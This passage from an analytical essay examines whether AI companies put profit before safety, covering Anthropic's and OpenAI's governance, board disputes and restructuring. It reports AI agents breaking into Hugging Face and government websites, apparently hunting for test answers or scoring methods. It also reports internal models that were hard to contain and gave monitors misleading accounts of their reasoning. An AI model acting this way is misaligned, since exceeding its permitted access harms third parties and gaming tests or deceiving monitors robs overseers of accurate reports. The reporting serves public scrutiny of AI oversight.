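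Anthropic's owners, including Kaplan, gained from the change. Less than two weeks before it, the company had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and nine months later it went public. An unconditional promise to stop training would have worried anyone buying the shares.

Yet a company worried only about its rivals would have written much the same rule. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader has more room for precautions than a team trying to catch up. Someone could also sincerely criticize the old policy for relying on tests that turned out to be less clear than Anthropic expected in 2023.

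The timing counts most against the company. In 2023 its models were far from the thresholds, so the promise cost it very little. It gave up the promise as the models came closer, when keeping it might have become expensive. The new rule also lets Anthropic judge for itself whether it is in the lead and how large the risk is. Executives who wanted to keep going could easily and sincerely decide that the company was not in the lead or that the risk was not large enough.

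### The refusal to the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic made the decision that is hardest to explain by profit. Pete Hegseth, the head of the American defence department, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. He argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

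President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

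The defence contract was worth at most $200 million. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated in court papers that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic depends for its computing power on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all military contractors, so an order that broad could have crippled it.

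Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the refusal. The company may have lost some sales, but nobody can say how many. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, and the refusal gave staff who had joined for the company's principles a reason to stay. Amodei could not have counted on these benefits when he refused, and the possible losses were much larger than a few weeks of new subscribers. Both points weigh against the cynical view that the refusal was marketing.

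OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although Altman later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The two companies had similar investors and wanted the same customer but behaved differently, so a financial stake evidently leaves executives some room to choose.

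The dispute was about how a customer could use a finished model. Anthropic gave up sales to keep its limits on use, but it did not have to slow its research or let a competitor overtake it. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that its leaders will sometimes put a principle before revenue, but weak evidence about what they would do if that meant falling behind competitors.

### Models that companies held back

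AI companies have also delayed products they could have sold. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for research. Amodei has said he feared that a release would set off a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one. By waiting, the company gave up the chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous. Nobody knew in 2022 how much a chatbot would be worth, though, so the sacrifice probably looks larger now than it felt then.

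In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations instead of the public, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Those organisations could fix their own programs before attackers had a similar model. This was a good safety reason, but the model also cost far more to run than its predecessors and Anthropic was short of chips, so it might have limited sales for a while anyway.

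On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, but also too likely to act without authorisation. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, entered government websites without permission.

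Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual conference for software developers the next day. Companies like to have a new model to show at such events, so the delay was badly timed for sales. Politically, though, the timing was good, because AI executives were to meet President Trump that same day and California was already investigating the company over the Hugging Face break-in. A second accident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Caution therefore had a partly financial motive too, since the company had reason to fear those consequences.

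By November, the same problem had grown at both companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than any on sale. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had written misleading accounts of their reasoning for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the companies should stop training new models.

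The companies may have a profit motive for not selling these models, because a model can earn money without being on sale. It can write the company's code, speed up the company's research and help train the next model. An AI company with a private model better than anything its rivals have may therefore prefer not to share it. Some of the people Mills describes favour keeping the best models inside the companies, which would sell only products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

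The test of whether executives put profits before safety will be what they do when holding back starts to hurt their companies. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees are well placed to make that prediction, and most of them stand to lose money if the companies slow down, but their fears are not evidence that executives have already made that choice. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to its delay in training a recent model.

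### Two researchers who left

Bengio's letter cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon left the AI industry altogether after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

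David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its errors were becoming too dangerous for that approach. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make good choices, and blamed a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

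Coxon's account, based on what he saw inside two companies, supports the rivalry explanation. Robinson's complaint about launches would fit either motive, since a launch brings in money and answers a competitor. It might fit neither, because a young company that has always learned by making mistakes could keep doing so out of habit.

Both men gave up well-paid jobs to say these things, so they were probably sincere, but they could still be wrong. People who resign over safety are usually those who were already most worried, and colleagues who were reassured by the same evidence generally do not publish their reasons for staying.

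Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon said but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He said this publicly less than two months before the company published its prospectus, when most firms would want their senior staff to sound confident. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it. Owning shares could affect how someone answers that question, but so could friendship, ambition or a real chance to help.

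### Comparing companies instead of decisions

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She compares the conduct of Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special structures meant to protect a public mission. She finds that all three end up following the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

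Anthropic's decision to refuse the Pentagon is an exception to that conclusion as she words it. The broader finding, that special structures have not made OpenAI and Anthropic behave very differently from Google, is harder to dismiss. Money may have overridden the structures, as Lévesque thinks, or competition may make the three companies behave alike, whoever owns them. Comparing the three can't show which explanation is right, because they all compete with one another. A structure might also have stopped some bad decisions that outsiders never heard about.

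Google's history is more informative about rivalry, because its ownership stayed the same while its competition changed. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would hurt its reputation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within three months Google had announced a rival, Bard. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to launch it. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

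Google had always wanted to make money, so the new competitor best explains why it changed pace. But the competitor mattered so much because ChatGPT threatened the search advertising that pays for nearly everything Google does.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities had published since 2020. It argues that business incentives steer the companies away from studying harm done by products already on sale, because the results could put off customers or lead to lawsuits. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use.

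But the universities, which had no products to protect, reached only 6%, and a gap of two percentage points leaves little for the profit motive to explain. Strauss and colleagues reply, in effect, that academics lack the data because the companies keep the records of how people use their models. That is a fair point, but it means the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money. Their stronger evidence is that the companies had largely stopped publishing on bias in models while universities continued.

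Lobbying over laws that would bind every company may distinguish these motives better than the evidence above. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to hire outside auditors every year. It would have applied to both OpenAI and its American rivals. OpenAI opposed the bill, writing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models. The governor vetoed it.

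*OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote to the governor to ask for shutdown controls and independent audits. These measures are close to what it had opposed two years earlier, in 2024. Rivalry with other American companies cannot explain that opposition, but profit, worry about China or a sincere belief in federal rules can. The later request is easier to explain, because by then OpenAI had seen what its agents could do and was under investigation.

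A desire to make money could explain most of these decisions. Nearly all of them could also be explained by fear of a competitor, or by an honest judgment, on uncertain evidence, that the risk was worth taking. The clearest exceptions are the exit agreements, which neither rivalry nor any view about safety required, and the refusal to the Pentagon, which is hard to explain by a desire to make money.

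## Whether a nonprofit board can overrule investors: the record at OpenAI

From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to put the mission ahead of investors' money. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. OpenAI then tried to end the nonprofit's control, but two state attorneys general pressed it into keeping a narrower form of that control.

### The rules of 2019

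The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's capped-profit company, and investors elected none of the directors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These included any decision to pay money out to investors or employees.

When OpenAI announced these rules, its board consisted of three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. Suppose all three employees held stakes, and the board had to choose between paying investors $500 million and spending the money on safety research. Only the five outsiders would vote, and any three of them could reject the payment.

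The rules covered stakes in OpenAI but not other reasons for favouring the company. Altman took no direct stake, so he could apparently vote on such questions even though he ran the business. Reid Hoffman, one of the outsiders, had a charitable foundation that had invested in OpenAI. He could not have kept the foundation's profits, but he might still have wanted it to have more money to give away.

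### Why a profit cap may not make investors careful

Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the shares came to be worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

A cap might also make investors less keen on dangerous products, since they would gain less from them. Weiss doubts this in a law review article, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. He imagines a start-up worth $100 million with two equal owners. Its managers want to add a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because of its cost. The company would gain $5 million on average, and the public would be safer.

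| Cap on an owner's payout | Payout if the value rises | Payout if the value falls | Average change for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $60 million | $45 million | Gains $2.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |

The owner with a $50 million cap has a financial reason to oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public. But the same cap can discourage recklessness. Suppose the managers want to rush out a product that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $140 million or lowering it to $70 million. An owner without a cap would gain $2.5 million on average, while an owner with a $50 million cap would lose $7.5 million. A cap close to the current value of the shares gives their owner a reason to avoid gambles in general, including gambles on safety.

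OpenAI's cap on investor returns probably had little effect for years. An investor who bought in at a valuation of $1 billion would reach the cap when the valuation hit $100 billion, or at a higher valuation if new shares had diluted the stake. OpenAI's valuation reached $157 billion in October 2024, and the company proposed its new structure two months later.

Many investors in AI want more than a return on their shares. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money that went into generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic benefits such as early access to technology. Microsoft, for example, could sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and a cap on the return from its shares did not limit that income.

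### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. The four were Sutskever and three outsiders who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

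Investors had no vote on the decision, but they and the staff had other ways to fight it. Brockman resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Weiss recounts that some investors considered writing off their holdings. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who now regretted his vote. On the fifth day the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

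The employees had money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and nobody could be sure that it would still do so without Altman. An employee with $2 million of vested shares might have been weeks away from selling them, and those shares could have become almost worthless if the company fell apart. The sale went ahead early the next year.

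Money was probably not the only reason so many employees signed. More than nine in ten did, almost certainly including recent recruits with few vested shares. Many liked Altman, or did not want to be the only person on their team to refuse. The board had also given them no reason to side with it.

The board's own conduct may explain the outcome as much as the money does. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It found that the directors had moved quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman answer their concerns. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and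 the directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and had let it find out about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said the directors acted in secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. That would explain why they surprised Altman, but not why they had so little to tell employees once he knew.

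Even a board that cared only about the public might have given in. Weiss gives the example of a product worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with another safety feature. An investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product now. Shutting down is worth 0, so the board releases the product, and society gets 5 instead of 15. If the product were worth –5 without the feature, the same board would let the company close.

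OpenAI's directors seem to have considered closing the company. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would have gone on building similar models at a company with no charitable duty. The directors could reasonably have thought that worse for the public than reinstating Altman.

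Weiss thinks the people the company could not survive without matter more than those who hold the votes. The board could replace a chief executive but not 700 engineers. Still, the episode did not directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous product, because the directors never told the staff that a particular model was unsafe. Some employees who signed the letter might have backed the board if it had shown them evidence of a serious danger.

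### How two attorneys general changed the plan

When OpenAI published its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had already been reviewing the idea for two months. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit exists to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired its own lawyers and financial advisers and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

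The signatories of the April 2025 letter wanted to keep the nonprofit in control, but some other opponents of the plan did not. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked California to transfer the charity's assets to independent nonprofits. In February 2025, Musk offered to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion, and the board refused.

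OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, and in October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on conditions. Four of the critics compared the outcome with what came before it in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Their main findings were these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
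| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | Hardly at all | Through the nonprofit's powers and 20 commitments |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, can appoint the company's directors. Those directors balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests on most matters, as in any public benefit corporation, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. If a model would earn $2 billion in its first three months on sale, but testers wanted those months to investigate a fault, the directors could not consider the $2 billion when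 deciding whether to wait.

Many decisions that affect safety are also ordinary business decisions. For example, directors could reasonably classify how much to spend on lobbying against a safety law as either a safety decision or a business one. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the risk is below the company's own limits. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The agreement with California also refers to powers the board gave the committee in September 2024, but OpenAI had not published the document granting them when it completed the restructuring.

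Shareholders gained a way to remove directors they think are too cautious. It takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, a removal it opposes would need the support of about 90% of the other shares. If new share sales cut its stake to 15%, 78% would be enough. The Foundation's board could also choose to give up the special shares that its control depends on.

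The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could tempt the committee to favour speed. A three-month delay would make little difference to a fifteen-year target, but a halt of several years might put it out of reach.

OpenAI may also have accepted nonprofit control out of self-interest. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's bid. Founders often use such rights to keep control of a company. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, their power to choose the company's board protects them against large shareholders such as Microsoft but does little for anyone else.

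Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the critics' statement, discussed the result in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from November 2025. He thought it was much better than the December plan, harder to defend than the old structure, and "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been. He most regretted that the company can now sell AGI like any other product.

### What the Musk verdict left open

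Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI was allowed to change its structure at all. But the verdict in May 2026 was that he had sued too late, so the case did not settle that question.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether Altman and Brockman broke a binding promise to run OpenAI as a charity, and whether they profited unfairly from donations. It also does not settle what an attorney general could claim, because neither California nor Delaware was a party to the case. OpenAI won, but no court has ruled that its restructuring honoured the original mission.

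### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but the two boards have mostly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have one more director who served only on its board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards by October 2026. The nine included David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who had joined in July.

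Nine people sit on both boards, which weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors. If the Foundation's other two directors wanted to replace a company director who put profit first, they would need four of the nine to join them to make a majority.

The memorandum addresses this by requiring annual training for people who serve on both boards, so that they know which duty applies when. Training may help a director who is confused, but it is unlikely to do much about sincere bias, which warnings did not reduce in Babcock and colleagues' experiments.

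One advantage of sharing directors is that people who attend the company's board meetings know much more about its plans than outsiders would. Weiss argues that overseers without a stake can do as much damage through ignorance as other directors do through greed, for example by blocking a safe product or missing a fault in a dangerous one. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings was meant to give an outsider the same knowledge, and the Foundation could extend that right to more directors who serve only the Foundation.

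### Paul Christiano and the committee's resources

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the second independent seat on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and can attend the company's board meetings, but cannot vote at them.

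Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a compliant overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, partly by slowing development where necessary, and he asked the public to judge the company by results that outsiders can check.

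Two months later he sounded more worried. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him telling an audience that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that AI would stop them from living normally within a year. This figure isn't directly comparable to his September estimate because it covers more kinds of harm. Wilkins finds it strange that someone who believes this would stay on OpenAI's board, but a committee that can halt a release is one of the few places where he could act on that belief.

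Christiano also advises the American government's centre for AI standards, where he now recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

Christiano's influence depends on the committee's other members. In November 2025 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone (a former head of the National Security Agency) and Nicole Seligman (a lawyer and former Sony executive). If all four are still there, Christiano has one vote in five, and three of the five also sit on the company's board.

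In the same month, 80,000 Hours described the members as part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. A committee like that can read a 300-page safety report, but it cannot rerun the tests or find out what the report omits. There appears to be no public record of the committee hiring its own experts since then. The memorandum does not make adequate staffing a condition of the agreement with California, although *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as one.

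The Foundation could get help without hiring anyone, because the memorandum lets it ask the company for employees, research and access to models, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. But nine of that board's eleven members also direct the company, which makes this power weaker than it would be for a separate board.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

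The restructured OpenAI faced its first big public test in the summer of 2026, during an evaluation of how well its models could hack. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

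In July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They reached five customer datasets and also got into systems belonging to customers of other companies. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it.

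The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because OpenAI was testing these models, not releasing them. The committee also oversees how the company develops models, so it could probably have demanded safer tests if it had known about the problem. But the staff on call made the decision in June, and nothing public suggests that anyone told the committee about the alert before the attack.

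OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. A better-equipped committee, with an expert working for it, might have asked earlier why OpenAI ran its most dangerous tests without those safeguards.

The public knows very little about what the committee did afterwards. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano was appointed, according to a TechCrunch article that appears in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). The committee may have been active in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether it demanded changes or approved whatever the executives proposed.

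The company did accept some costs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new protections would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Experts estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new protections were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in. The changes show that OpenAI would spend money on safety after a public embarrassment, but they don't show whether the Foundation made it do so.

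Another dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee without its own staff has to rely on teams like this one for information, so a reorganisation could affect the committee's work even if nobody lost their job.

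In October the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed appealed to the committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company and write clear rules on what employees may share with them. They added that Balesni had discussed his work on cross-company safety commitments with members of the board. If so, some directors knew about at least part of the work that preceded his dismissal. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The committee does not appear to have published its own reply.

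### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts and other material that was already public (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

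OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, paid for an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It accused the state of singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's claims rest on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law. He could use both against an ordinary company such as Google, so he did not need OpenAI's unusual structure to bring this case. The 2025 agreement gave him regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and a right to information about its progress towards its mission, but if his account is right, he did not get the full list of incidents through them.

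The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would cost the Foundation and the company $400,000 between them. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and a judge to order it to stop them. That order could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, even if its shareholders or directors objected.

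Suing the Foundation as well as the company could make the Foundation's directors more watchful, since they now know that a state may hold the Foundation responsible for failures in the business. But any penalty the Foundation pays will come out of money meant for charity.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

The founders of DeepMind tried to get similar protection inside an ordinary company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members. The founders then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, and that the talks had ended that year without an agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

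DeepMind's researchers were hard to replace, as OpenAI's were, and could have threatened to leave. But Google owned the laboratory, paid its bills and had plenty of other AI researchers. No attorney general could step in, because DeepMind had no charitable assets to protect. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could loosen its charity's control, because its founders had set up the charity before they took investors' money. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold their company, when Google had little reason to grant it.

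## Whether trustees without shares can steer a listed company: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders set up their safeguard while they still owned the company, earlier than DeepMind's founders did. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it created a special class of stock and gave it to a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares. Later investors knew about the trust when they bought in. But no charity controls Anthropic, so an attorney general has no charitable purpose to enforce, and much more depends on the trustees.

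### How the trust works

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust exists to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI accepted a stricter instruction in 2025, under which its directors may consider only the mission when making decisions about safety.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. According to Zinner, the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew any number of times.

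The prospectus calls the trustees "financially disinterested". Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They hold no equity and take no share of the profits, but they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year as trustees. A trustee who wants to keep that income needs the goodwill of the other trustees, which is safer than needing the founders'. Owning no Anthropic stock is also a fairly narrow test, since someone who passes it could still own shares in Google or Nvidia.

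The trustees elect four of the company's seven directors but do not run the company themselves. The promise of financial disinterest covers the trustees, not the directors, and listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. Under Delaware law, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing the corporation's purpose against profit.

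By early October 2026, directors elected by the trust had outnumbered the others for less than six weeks. The trust gained the right to a fourth seat in February 2026 and filled all four on 14 April, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had elected earlier, left on 22 May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

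### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from profits by issuing five classes of stock. Only Class A was on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
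| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) points out that the prospectus warns Class A shareholders they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Selling more Class A shares does not change this, because the founders' single share keeps 50.1% of that vote however many other shares exist.

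The founders decide by majority how to cast that vote, so four people can control it. If they cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders lose the extra votes once fewer than three of them remain in their joint company. The trust would keep its four seats, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

Anthropic's structure partly resembles those of other listed companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with The New York Times, where one family's special shares elect most of the board. But that family owns part of the newspaper and gains when it does well, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from Anthropic's profits.

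### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that would earn $3 billion in its first three months. Testers have seen signs that it hides what it is doing, and four of the seven directors want to delay the release for those three months to find out why.

The trustees cannot order the delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in July 2026, it called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trustees can act as a check only indirectly, by choosing directors and giving advice.

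Management normally makes the first decision about a release. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead, and shared their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before the release. Kaplan, one of the founders, became the Responsible Scaling Officer that month. Both decision-makers therefore had very large holdings, while the trustees could see the evidence but could not veto the release.

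If the four directors voted for a delay, it would pass, and they could dismiss a chief executive who refused to accept it. Public shareholders could sell their shares in protest, but they could not remove any of the four. The founders could replace only the three directors elected by the general vote.

The founders could not easily remove the trust from the company's charter either. Under Delaware law, the board must first propose a change to the charter, and holders of a class of stock normally get a separate vote on a change that weakens their rights. The trust owns the only Class T share, so removing it this way needs its consent.

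The result could be different if one of the trust's four seats were empty and the other directors split three to three. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have released the model with his casting vote. According to Zinner, one of the trust's seats is harder to fill because it needs an additional approval.

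The trustees would be in a weaker position if their own directors sided with management. They could replace those directors, but that could take months, as Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four, and customers would have been using the model for some time by then. The new directors could withdraw the model but not undo any harm it had already done.

The right to choose directors is better suited to slow problems, such as a company that neglects safety year after year. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a particular release directly, although it has fewer safeguards to keep its members from also sitting on the company's board.

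The trust may get some warning of unusual decisions. Before the listing, the company had to tell it in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of most of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. With advance notice, the trust could try to do so through the directors it elects.

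### Who can overrule the trustees

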